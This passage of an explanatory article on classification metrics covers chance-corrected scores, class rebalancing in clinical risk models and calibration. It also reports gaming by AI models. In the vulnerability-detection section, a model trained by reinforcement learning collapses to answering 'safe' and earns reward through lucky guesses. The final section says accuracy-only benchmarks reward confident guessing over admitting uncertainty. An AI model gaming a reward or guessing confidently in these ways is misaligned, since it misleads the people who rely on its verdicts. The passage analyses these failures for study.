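The ranking of cases is the same in every row, but the share of positives found varies from 10% to 84%. MCC and kappa give almost the same threshold as F1 here, so correcting for chance makes little difference to which cases get a positive label. Maximising any of the three misses about two-thirds of the positives. Maximising informedness finds most of them, but produces about 19 false alarms for each one found.

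### When positives become very rare

Holzmann and Klar object to F1, kappa and MCC because the classifiers that maximise them find a smaller share of the positives as the base rate falls. In the setting of the table, the best classifier for F1 finds 62% of positives at a base rate of 10%, 32% at 1%, 13% at 0.1% and 5% at 0.01%. This share goes to zero for F1 and kappa but not for MCC. For MCC, it falls from 77% at a base rate of 30% to 32% at 1% in their simulation, and their formulas give a limit of about 9% in this setting.

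MCC behaves differently because of the square root in its denominator. When positives are extremely rare, F1 and kappa rank classifiers in nearly the same order as TPR/FPR, while MCC's ranking is close to that of TPR/√FPR. With normally distributed classes like these, a stricter threshold always raises TPR/FPR, however few positives remain above it, whereas TPR/√FPR peaks and then falls. Holzmann and Klar also tried skewed and heavy-tailed distributions, and again the best thresholds under all three scores became much stricter as positives became rarer.

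Holzmann and Klar found the same pattern in records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom had fallen seriously behind on a payment. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, detected 54% of those who had fallen behind at the threshold that maximised MCC. After four-fifths of that group were removed at random from the training and test data, the share detected at the best threshold for MCC fell to 25%. With gradient boosting, it fell from 48% to 12%.

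A classifier can be right to find a smaller share of positives when they are rarer. If one miss counts as much as 24.5 false alarms, the classifier with the lowest total loss in the simulated setting finds 62% of positives at a base rate of 1% and only 20% at 0.1%. Finding each positive takes more false alarms as positives become rarer, and at some point the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit. The objection to a falling share is much stronger when the base rate merely reflects how someone collected the data, which is the situation Holzmann and Klar begin with. Removing borrowers from a dataset doesn't change how many of a lender's customers fail to pay, so it shouldn't change which of them the lender flags.

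Their remedy is to add a constant, d, to the part of each denominator that shrinks. The modified MCC is

informedness × √[(d + p(1 − p))/(d + b(1 − b))].

The modified MCC equals the ordinary MCC when d = 0 and approaches informedness as d grows. The modified kappa is a weighted average of kappa and informedness, and there is a similar version of F1. At the best threshold for the modified MCC with d = 0.1, the random forest identified 67% of the borrowers in the full data and 62% after the removal. The FPR was also higher, at 11% and 10%, compared with 6% and 2% for the ordinary MCC.

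The constant limits how strict the best threshold can be. If d is 0.1, the best classifier labels a case positive whenever its features are more than six times as likely among positives as among negatives. At a base rate of 1%, a miss therefore always counts as at least 99/6, or 16.5, false alarms. Choosing d sets a minimum cost ratio, though few people would recognise it as one. The choice also affects which of A and B scores higher. With d = 0.05 the modified MCC is 0.51 for A and 0.52 for B, and with d = 0.1 it is 0.60 for A and 0.51 for B. Holzmann and Klar suggest trying several values and comparing the resulting classifiers on the ROC curve.

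In a 2025 comparison, de la Cruz Huayanay and colleagues reported favourable results for MCC and kappa. They tested which scores could tell a correctly specified statistical model from a misspecified one, using thresholds already chosen by kappa. Their results therefore don't address the objection, which is about the thresholds people get by maximising the scores themselves.

Stating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm is often easier than choosing d, and a rough range may be enough. A clinic that considers a miss at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm should choose A, because 50 is above 24.5, and one that puts the ratio between 5 and 10 should choose B. If the plausible range includes 24.5, the clinic needs to find out more about the harm each error does, since none of the corrected scores contains that information.

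## Clinical risk models: rebalancing the data and the loss of calibration

Medical researchers often respond to unequal classes by changing the training data instead of the score. They build clinical risk models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer an event such as death in intensive care. Most of these outcomes are rare, so a model whose threshold stays at 0.5 labels hardly anyone positive. To prevent this, researchers make the two classes equal in size before training, usually in one of three ways:

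- Random undersampling discards negatives at random until only as many remain as there are positives.
- Random oversampling draws the same positives repeatedly, so the data contain many copies of each.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents positives. It takes a real positive, finds the most similar other positives (usually five), and adds new cases at random points on the lines between them. Halfway between a 40-year-old with a 50 mm tumour and a 50-year-old with a 90 mm tumour, it would put a 45-year-old with a 70 mm tumour.

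Giving positives more weight in the training loss has much the same effect as copying them.

### What balancing does to a probability

If 5% of patients have a disease, there are 19 negatives per positive, and undersampling keeps about one negative in 19. Take a group of patients who look identical to the model, one in 20 of whom has the disease. Undersampling keeps the one positive and, on average, one of the 19 negatives, so the model learns that the risk in this group is 50%. For any group,

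odds after balancing = odds before balancing × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the base rate. Copying every positive 19 times gives the same result.

| True risk, at a base rate of 5% | Risk learned from balanced data |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

In the ideal case, a model learns the right probabilities for whatever data it is trained on, and balancing the classes raises every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But a threshold of 0.5 now corresponds to a true risk equal to the base rate, which is the best threshold for informedness. In Holzmann and Klar's simulated classes, with an AUC of 0.92 and a base rate of 1%, balancing would raise TPR at a threshold of 0.5 from 10% to 84%, and balanced accuracy from 55% to 84%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 1% would give the same decisions without distorting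 the probabilities.

Rebalancing can greatly distort predicted risks. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, lists correction for class imbalance as a methodological problem. One of its examples is a suicide model trained with 124 times as much weight on people who died by suicide as on those who did not. This multiplies the odds by 124, so a person with a risk of 0.8% would get a predicted risk of 50%.

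If the true base rate is known, dividing the odds by the same factor undoes the shift. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from a stroke trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the balanced models, with the same AUC. Le Folgoc and colleagues argue for correcting for the base rate during training, because a model that learns from the wrong base rate may also learn the wrong associations. Their training loss divides the probability the model gives the correct label by its average probability for that label, so predicting the common label reduces the loss by less.

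### Ovarian tumours

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared balancing the training data with moving the classification threshold. It used data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near the ovary. The tumour was malignant in 658 of them (20%). The researchers used logistic regression, with and without a penalty against overfitting, to predict malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. They fitted the models to the original training data and to three balanced versions, then tested every model on 674 women who were not in the training data.

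AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for all the models. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate was about 30% and the false positive rate was 4%. Either balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 0.192 with the original data (the share of malignant tumours in the training set) gave a true positive rate of 69% to 75% and a false positive rate of 22% to 26%. Balancing therefore had no advantage over moving the threshold.

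Rebalancing damaged calibration. The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the log odds of every prediction so that the average prediction matches the observed share of positives. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. The intercept was 0.05 to 0.06 for the models trained on the original data and −1.32 to −1.50 for those trained on rebalanced data. The odds formula gives a value close to this, −ln 4.2 or −1.44, because the training set had 4.2 benign tumours per malignant one. At that intercept, a woman with a 10% risk of cancer would get a prediction of about 32%.

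To see what this would mean in a clinic, van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated net benefit, which is

(TP − FP × t/(1 − t))/N,

where t is the risk at which the clinic would refer a patient to a specialist. Referring nobody scores 0. The balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so a clinic using them would have done better to refer nobody. With the odds inflated 4.2 times, a prediction of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, and the clinic would refer many women whose risk was well below its own threshold.

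The researchers also simulated 24 settings, with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, and repeated each one 2,000 times. Balancing never raised the median AUC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially with few positives and many predictors. In the most extreme setting, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives for estimating the effects of 24 predictors. At a base rate of 1%, the median calibration intercept after balancing was −4.5 or lower, again close to the formula's value of −ln 99 (about −4.6).

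### Other algorithms and other patients

Balancing might help models more flexible than logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested six algorithms in 18 simulated settings. Two of the algorithms undersample internally. The table shows the median AUC for the other four in one setting, with 2% positives and about 1,800 training cases.

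| Training data | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Oversampled | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| SMOTE | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Balancing clearly improved how well the support vector machine ranked patients and, to a lesser extent, how well the random forest did. The support vector machine may have gained more because it fits a boundary between the classes and does not estimate probabilities directly. But even after balancing, neither model had a higher AUC than logistic regression on the original data. XGBoost got worse with every form of balancing.

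Balancing generally made predictions too high, as in the ovarian study. Undersampled models had Brier scores between 0.17 and 0.21, whereas predicting zero risk for everyone would have scored 0.02. Copying positives and generating synthetic ones also made many predictions too extreme. With about 36 positives in the training set, oversampling makes an average of about 49 copies of each, and a flexible model can easily fit the peculiarities of those few patients as if they were signs of disease.

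Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated the models by adding a constant to the log odds of every prediction. This corrected the average prediction, but the predictions were still too spread out. After recalibration, balancing still improved calibration in a few cases, all of them support vector machines trained on undersampled data or random forests trained on undersampled or oversampled data. The results were similar for real intensive-care patients. Every model trained on balanced data overestimated the risk of death, and balancing slightly raised the AUC of the support vector machine but of no other model.

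Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on real patients in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class balance in the training data. The table shows five of their undersampling results. The expected intercept comes from the odds formula, and the last column is the Brier score, p(1 − p), for predicting the base rate p for every patient.

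| Outcome and model | Base rate | Expected intercept | Actual intercept | AUC, before and after | Brier score, before and after | Stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pima women (logistic regression) | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.158, 0.168 | 0.227 |
| Self-reported diabetes (neural network) | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.098, 0.183 | 0.120 |
| Coronary disease (logistic regression) | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.089, 0.212 | 0.099 |
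| Death in intensive care (gradient boosting) | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.034, 0.155 | 0.044 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care (random forest) | 1.8% | −3.97 | −3.66 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.016, 0.118 | 0.018 |

In the first four rows, the shift that the formula predicts accounts for almost all of the miscalibration. A model of survival in sepsis shows the same shift in the opposite direction. Survivors made up 92.6% of the data, so balancing the classes made the predicted chance of survival too low.

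Across the ten datasets, the median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, and the median Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. The original model for cardiovascular death was a poor baseline. Its Brier score was 0.201 before any resampling, whereas predicting the base rate for every patient would have scored about 0.026, so the model may already have given extra weight to the deaths.

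Andersen and colleagues found a higher AUC after balancing only for low blood sugar. With 3.7 million readings, undersampling still left plenty of data, and they suggest that it reduced the majority class's influence on how the trees split. The original forest was also poorly calibrated, with predictions that were far too extreme. Undersampling made them less extreme but made the average prediction much too high. They tested only equal class sizes and note that a milder ratio such as one to four might do less harm.

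### Gains from invented patients

Some researchers report much larger gains. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days; 10% did. The table shows AUCs from their study. ADASYN, like SMOTE, generates synthetic positive cases.

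| | Original data | Undersampling | SMOTE, equal classes | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Welvaars and colleagues write that they resampled only the training set, but they calculated the scores by cross-validation on each dataset, and their results suggest that they resampled the test cases too. As SMOTE raised the share of positives from 20% to 50%, the AUC of logistic regression stayed at 0.77, while its TPR rose from 20% to 72% and its precision from 0.58 to 0.71. On an unchanged test set, a model that ranks patients no better but labels many more of them positive should lose precision, whereas precision would rise if the test set also contained more positives.

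If so, the models were tested partly on invented patients who closely resembled patients in their training data. This would explain why the very large gains appear only with methods that invent patients. The smaller gains from undersampling, for the neural network and for a support vector machine (0.68 to 0.74), are more credible. The study's worse Brier scores would not be comparable either, because predicting the base rate for every patient gives a score of 0.09 when the base rate is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%.

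This mistake seems to have misled research on predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The public dataset has only 300 recordings, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Many studies reported near-perfect predictions, although no single feature had an AUC above about 0.7 over all the recordings. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues reproduced eleven studies that appeared to have oversampled before separating training from test data. They concluded that oversampling before the split was the most likely cause of the near-perfect results.

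Reproducing a study to find its errors is slow and sometimes unnecessary. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses the premature-birth studies to show that checking whether the reported scores are consistent with each other can expose such flaws.

### Training on a proper score, and the limit of the Brier score

The alternative to rebalancing is to train the model on a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to the true probabilities, and then set the decision threshold according to how harmful each type of error is. Ordinary logistic regression already minimises one such rule, the log score, so no new method is needed. The models trained on the original data in the ovarian study worked this way.

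Researchers often use the Brier score to check the result. To see what it measures, group the cases by their stated probability f, and let o be the observed share of positives in each group. Then, averaging over all cases,

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination, since it grows as the groups' shares of positives move away from the base rate. The third, p(1 − p), depends only on the base rate p. A forecaster who states the base rate for everyone has no calibration error and no discrimination, and so scores p(1 − p).

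The score is therefore a sum in which good calibration can outweigh a complete lack of discrimination. Suppose 5% of cases are positive, and a model gives every positive a probability of 0.9 and every negative 0.3.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0.9 for positives, 0.3 for negatives | 0.086 | 0.0475 | 0.086 |
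| The same model, with all odds reduced equally | 0.019 | 0.0475 | 0.019 |
| The same model, with observed frequencies | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 |

The model ranks the cases perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but its Brier score is worse than that of giving every case the same probability. A developer who chose by the Brier score alone would discard a perfect ranking for a forecast that doesn't distinguish between cases. In a real example, the undersampled forest for low blood sugar had the highest AUC of the versions tested, 0.91, but its Brier score was more than six times that of predicting the base rate for every case.

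The Brier score is still proper, since the true probabilities would score best. But when two forecasts are both wrong, the one with the better score may separate the classes less well.

Recalibration fixes the problem in this example. Subtracting about 2.58 from the log odds of every case, as in the third row, makes the average prediction equal the base rate. The predictions become 0.40 for positives and 0.03 for negatives, and the Brier score falls well below 0.0475. Replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its group, as in the last row, removes the remaining error. Neither step changes the ranking, so recalibration can't help a model that ranks patients badly. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also found that recalibration removed the shift in their simulations, but they consider balancing followed by recalibration worthwhile only if balancing improves the ranking.

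Even among reasonably calibrated models, the Brier score barely reflects how well a model ranks patients when positives are rare. In Carriero and colleagues' setting with 2% positives, all four models trained on the original data had a Brier score of 0.02, although their AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. Predicting a 2% risk for everyone would also have scored 0.02. Differences are easier to see when the Brier score is divided by p(1 − p), the score for predicting the base rate p for everyone. For coronary disease, 0.089/0.099 is about 0.9, so the original model's Brier score was about a tenth lower than the score for predicting the base rate.

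### What to report

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, written for STRATOS, an initiative on statistical methods, recommends four things for every model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

- AUC, for discrimination.
- A calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies.
- Net benefit over a range of thresholds, for clinical usefulness.
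- A plot of the predicted probabilities, separately for patients with and without the outcome.

The list does not include the Brier score. Measuring discrimination and calibration separately avoids the trade-off in the last example, where a constant forecast scored better than one that ranked the cases perfectly.

Andersen and colleagues write that AUC can mislead when events are rare, because a model can combine a high AUC with very low precision. They therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR. The STRATOS guidance counters that AUC is meant to measure only separation, and that the area under the precision-recall curve ignores true negatives and changes with the base rate. The sepsis model supports this view. Its AUC was 0.70. Its precision-recall area was 0.97, but a random ranking would have scored about 0.93 because nearly everyone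 survived.

Andersen and colleagues recommended in 2026 training on the original data where possible, reporting calibration, and moving the threshold to get the desired TPR. Anyone who resamples should check calibration on independent data and recalibrate before using the model on patients.

Calibrated probabilities also let clinics with different treatment thresholds use the same model. The STRATOS guidance describes ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, often with a threshold of 10%, but clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%. If a model were trained on balanced data and its odds were not corrected, a surgeon using a 40% threshold would operate extensively on women whose true risk was much lower.

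## Language models trained to find software vulnerabilities: the collapse to answering "safe"

Balancing the classes, as the clinical researchers did, doesn't always stop a model from favouring one answer. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and Wang (2025) trained a language model to find security flaws, using data in which half the functions were vulnerable. Under one reward that seemed sensible, the model learned to call nearly every function safe.

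Li and colleagues took their data from repairs to open-source programs in C and C++. Each repair gives two versions of a function, from just before and just after the repair, along with other code the function relies on. The two versions can be almost identical. In one pair, the original version of a keyboard driver schedules a task that might run after someone has unplugged the keyboard and the system has freed the memory the task needs. The repaired version first checks whether the keyboard is still there. The researchers used 15,760 functions for training and 1,970 of the most recent for testing.

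The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to imitate correct analyses by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The reinforcement learning method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each function, it works like this:

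1. The model writes several analyses of the function (eight in this study), each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".
2. A program or a second language model gives each analysis a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the analysis's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that analyses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

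Suppose a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If only one of the eight analyses is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the other seven has about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function.

### Two rewards that failed

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, a later study on nearly the same data, define two simple rewards and describe what each did to the model:

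- The verdict reward was +1 for a correct "vulnerable" or "safe" and −1 otherwise. It left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.
- The type reward was +1 for naming the right type of flaw in CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and −1 otherwise. (A type directly above or below the right one in the catalogue also counted.) Performance fell sharply as the model came to call nearly every function safe.

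*VULPO* reports both failures too, but the same researchers ran both studies, so the second is not an independent check.

An early experiment in *VULPO* used a verdict reward with a small bonus for following the required format. The false positive rates and informedness below are calculated from the accuracy, TPR and precision the paper reports.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Informedness |
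|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3% | 28.6% | 22.0% | 0.07 |
| Trained by imitation | 58.4% | 46.7% | 29.8% | 0.17 |
| Trained by GRPO on the verdict | 57.6% | 45.1% | 29.9% | 0.15 |

GRPO did slightly worse than imitation, even on accuracy, which the reward mostly measured. The two models also had almost the same false positive rate, so this reward did not produce a collapse to "safe". The poor result looks like a failure of training rather than gaming of the reward.

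Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to lucky guesses. A model can earn the full reward with a mistaken analysis that happens to end in the right verdict, and training then makes that kind of analysis more likely. Peirce's model suggests how common this might be. At an informedness of 0.17, the language model would work out the answer for 17% of functions and guess the rest, and about seven in ten of its correct verdicts would be luck. Larger models also reach right verdicts for wrong reasons. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged 84% of vulnerable functions but named the right type of flaw in only 35% of those cases.

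### Why equal numbers still favoured "safe"

With the type reward, the model gets credit for lucky verdicts less often, but "vulnerable" also becomes much harder to get right than "safe". The model must name the type of vulnerability to get any credit for answering "vulnerable", while "safe" is a complete answer by itself.

Suppose a function is vulnerable with probability p, given what the model can tell about it, and that the model names the right type with probability q when it is. The answer "safe" is right with probability 1 − p. A claim of vulnerability is right with probability pq. The claim therefore has the higher expected reward only if pq > 1 − p, which means

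p > 1/(1 + q).

If q is 0.3, the model should claim a vulnerability only when it is at least 77% sure there is one. A model that can't tell the two versions apart would be right 50% of the time if it always answered "safe", but only 15% of the time if it always claimed a vulnerability.

The real value of q may have been even lower. Li and colleagues checked 138 correct "vulnerable" verdicts by Qwen3-4B and found that only 16 named the right type of vulnerability. That puts q at about 0.12 and the threshold at 0.90. Imitation training would have raised q, but they don't say by how much. When a model's verdicts are right 58% of the time, 77% confidence will rarely be justified, let alone 90%.

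So the classes are equal in number but unequal in difficulty, and the effect on the verdicts is the same as if they were unequal in number. Let a change to the model lower its TPR by x and its FPR by y, while q stays the same. The share of rewarded answers changes by (y − qx)/2, so the reward rises while informedness falls whenever

y < x < y/q.

This is the window from the first worked example, with 1/q in place of the number of negatives per positive. At q = 0.3, the type reward on classes of equal size favours "safe" as strongly as plain accuracy would on data with 3.3 safe functions per vulnerable one. Resampling to balance the classes can't help, because they are already balanced.

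GRPO can also trap a model once it has moved towards "safe". Suppose seven of the eight analyses say "safe" and one claims a vulnerability. On a repaired function, the claim is wrong and gets an advantage of −2.6. On a vulnerable function, it gets +2.6 if it names the right type, but if it names the wrong one, all eight analyses are wrong and nothing changes. At q = 0.3, ten such claims on repaired functions bring ten penalties, while ten on vulnerable functions bring only three rewards. Claims therefore become rarer, until all eight analyses nearly always say "safe". The rewards within each group are then identical, and the model gets no signal that would bring the claims back. (A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer can also settle on a single answer, by a different route.)

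This derivation assumes that any claim that repaired code is vulnerable counts as wrong. Li and colleagues do not state whether the type reward was that strict. When they evaluate models by type, they accept such a claim if it names a different type from the repaired flaw. If the reward did the same, and a model named the original type equally often for the flawed and repaired versions, the threshold would be one half for any q, and the collapse would need another explanation.

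### A second group's experience

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, saw a similar shift in a model with 7 billion parameters. After training it by imitation, they tried GRPO with four levels of reward. The reward was highest for a correct verdict with the right vulnerability type, lower for a correct verdict alone, lower still for a wrong answer, and lowest for a badly formatted one. They report that the false negative rate rose dramatically, but give no figures. They left reinforcement learning out of their final method.

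They hypothesise that the model avoided the harder task of naming the type of vulnerability. They add that a group in which every analysis fails produces no penalty. That would help explain why a model keeps answering "safe", but not why it starts claiming vulnerabilities less often, since that happens in groups with mixed rewards.

Partial credit for the verdict should have weakened the incentive to answer "safe". If a correct verdict with the wrong type earns half the credit of one with the right type, the threshold at q = 0.3 falls from 0.77 to 0.61. But Nie and colleagues used only functions that their two teacher models had failed to analyse correctly, so q was probably very low. Their results are consistent with an imbalance of difficulty but are not a clean test of it, because ordinary class imbalance would also have added to the effect if most of those functions were safe.

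### Scoring by pairs

A model that always gives the same answer classifies half of these functions correctly, so its accuracy makes it look mediocre rather than collapsed. Li and colleagues' main score instead counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both the vulnerable and the repaired version right. A model that always says "safe" or always says "vulnerable" gets one version in every pair wrong, so it scores 0.

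The pair score is still not chance-corrected. A model that tosses a coin for each version gets both labels right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Subtracting the share of pairs with both versions wrong from the share with both right corrects for this, and the result equals informedness.

Whether 25% is the right comparison depends on what counts as a correct answer. For a vulnerable function, Li and colleagues require the model to identify the flaw that the programmers later repaired. For the repaired version, they accept any answer except that the original flaw is still there, so the model can answer "safe" or report some other flaw. They are more lenient here because they know from the data that one flaw is gone, but not whether the function has others.

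The next table applies this standard, so a "positive" now means a report of the known flaw. The table's other models are from 2025, and informedness is again calculated from the reported shares.

| Model | Both right | Known flaw reported in both | In neither | Both wrong | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 7.5% | 1.2% | 87.6% | 3.8% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 15.0% | 2.4% | 79.7% | 3.0% | 0.12 |
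| VULPO-4B | 22.6% | 5.4% | 65.8% | 6.2% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.6% | 3.5% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.2% | 4.2% | 71.0% | 2.6% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.5% | 3.6% | 72.0% | 2.0% | 0.21 |

VULPO-4B, Li and colleagues' final model, gets 22.6% of pairs right. A coin toss would score higher, but it isn't a fair baseline because it doesn't identify a flaw. VULPO-4B reported the known flaw in 28% of its analyses of vulnerable functions and 12% of its analyses of repaired ones, or about 20% overall. A model that couldn't tell the two versions apart, and reported the flaw 20% of the time for both, would get at most 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of pairs right. VULPO-4B scores higher than that, and higher than the same model trained by imitation alone.

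Li and colleagues rank VULPO-4B first because it has the highest pair score, 0.1 points above DeepSeek-V3.1. Its informedness is lower, at 0.16 compared with 0.21, because it gets both versions wrong three times as often. VULPO-4B has a larger lead, 54% to 42%, on a second score, the share of pairs a model gets right at least once in eight tries. But guesses that vary from try to try also raise that score, and the model that reports the flaw 20% of the time for both versions could reach 75%.

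The "in neither" column includes pairs where the model reported the wrong flaw, as well as pairs it called safe twice. DeepSeek-R1 is at 69% there, although it called most vulnerable functions vulnerable, because it usually reported the wrong flaw. Under the lenient rule for repaired code, unrelated false alarms don't count against a model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in *From SFT to RL* that precision measured this way is an upper bound. A programmer who used one of these models to check ordinary code would have to investigate those false alarms too.

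### Larger rewards for the harder label

The VULPO method changes the reward in two ways. First, a second language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares each analysis with the official description of the flaw and with the repair. It checks whether the analysis reaches the right conclusion, points to the right lines of code and explains the cause. In the first version, a correct conclusion scored 0.6 and an incorrect one −0.6, and the code location and the explanation could each add up to 0.2.

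Second, VULPO multiplies the rewards and penalties on vulnerable functions by a weight w greater than 1. Under the strict grading in the derivation, a claim then pays if

p > 1/(1 + wq).

Setting w to 1/q, or about 3.3 when q is 0.3, brings the threshold back to one half. But q should rise as the model learns, and a fixed weight can then become too large. If w is still 3.3 when q reaches 0.6, reporting a flaw has a higher expected reward than answering "safe" whenever the chance of a flaw is above one in three. This roughly fits the results of Li and colleagues, who found that the model tended not to report flaws with a small weight, improved with a moderate one, and got worse with a very large one, producing more false positives.

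The weight would have no effect in standard GRPO. All eight analyses in a group concern the same function, so they have the same weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. VULPO leaves out that division, but Li and colleagues give a different reason. They say that dividing gives too much influence to functions the model already handles well. To reduce that influence, they also give each function a weight that falls from 3 to 0 as the share of correct analyses in its group rises.

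They then trained the model without one or both of the weights.

| Weight for vulnerable functions | Weight for each function's difficulty | Pair score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19.9% | 0.367 |
| Yes | No | 20.6% | 0.385 |
| No | Yes | 20.1% | 0.373 |
| Yes | Yes | 22.6% | 0.401 |

Removing the weight for vulnerable functions lowers the pair score from 22.6% to 20.1%, and removing the other weight lowers it almost as much. These differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change their order. No version of the model collapsed, even with both weights removed. In *From SFT to RL*, a model trained without a weight for vulnerable functions reached 21.1%. Weighting vulnerable functions may help, but it can't be what prevents the collapse.

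Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more detailed reward, which gives no points for a correct verdict based on the wrong flaw. When they rewarded only the conclusion, and not the location or the explanation, training was unstable and gave the worst results. But their grading of repaired code may also have mattered. Under VULPO's reward, a model can report a different flaw in repaired code and still be marked correct, so "safe" is no longer the only answer rewarded there. By the derivation, this alone could lower the threshold from 0.77 to about one half. If the type reward treated every report of a flaw in repaired code as wrong, the later reward's leniency might explain much of the improvement. Training with the type reward under both grading rules would show how much.

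Before reinforcement learning in *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues dropped every pair that the model got right in all eight tries or in none, since such pairs seemed to offer little to learn from. The pair score after training was 16.0% with this filter and 18.8% without it. Most of the training pairs were very hard for the model, so the filter removed a large part of the data, including functions that the model might have learned to analyse later in training.

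## Language models rewarded for stating their confidence

The verdict reward for finding vulnerabilities gave a lucky guess the same score as a sound analysis. Developers often use the same kind of reward to train language models to answer questions, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing therefore scores higher than abstaining unless p is zero, when they score the same.

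In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why language models keep producing hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern the model could learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers judge models by benchmarks that give no credit for it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade answers only as right or wrong.

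One proposal is to tell the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. This is the same expected-cost threshold as before, with wrong answers in place of false alarms.

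Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured what a developer loses by reducing guesses. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four models, with and without a simple check in which the model answers twice and compares its answers. If the answers disagree, the system abstains. The table's figures for wrong answers are derived from the scores they report.

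| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with | Right minus wrong, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who went by accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, as in the last column, all four models scored higher with the check, even though they hadn't been told about the penalty. Telling them matters more when the penalty is larger, because a model that knows the penalty can abstain more often. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9 all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. The experiment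 changed the prompts and not the training, so it shows which system a leaderboard would favour, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

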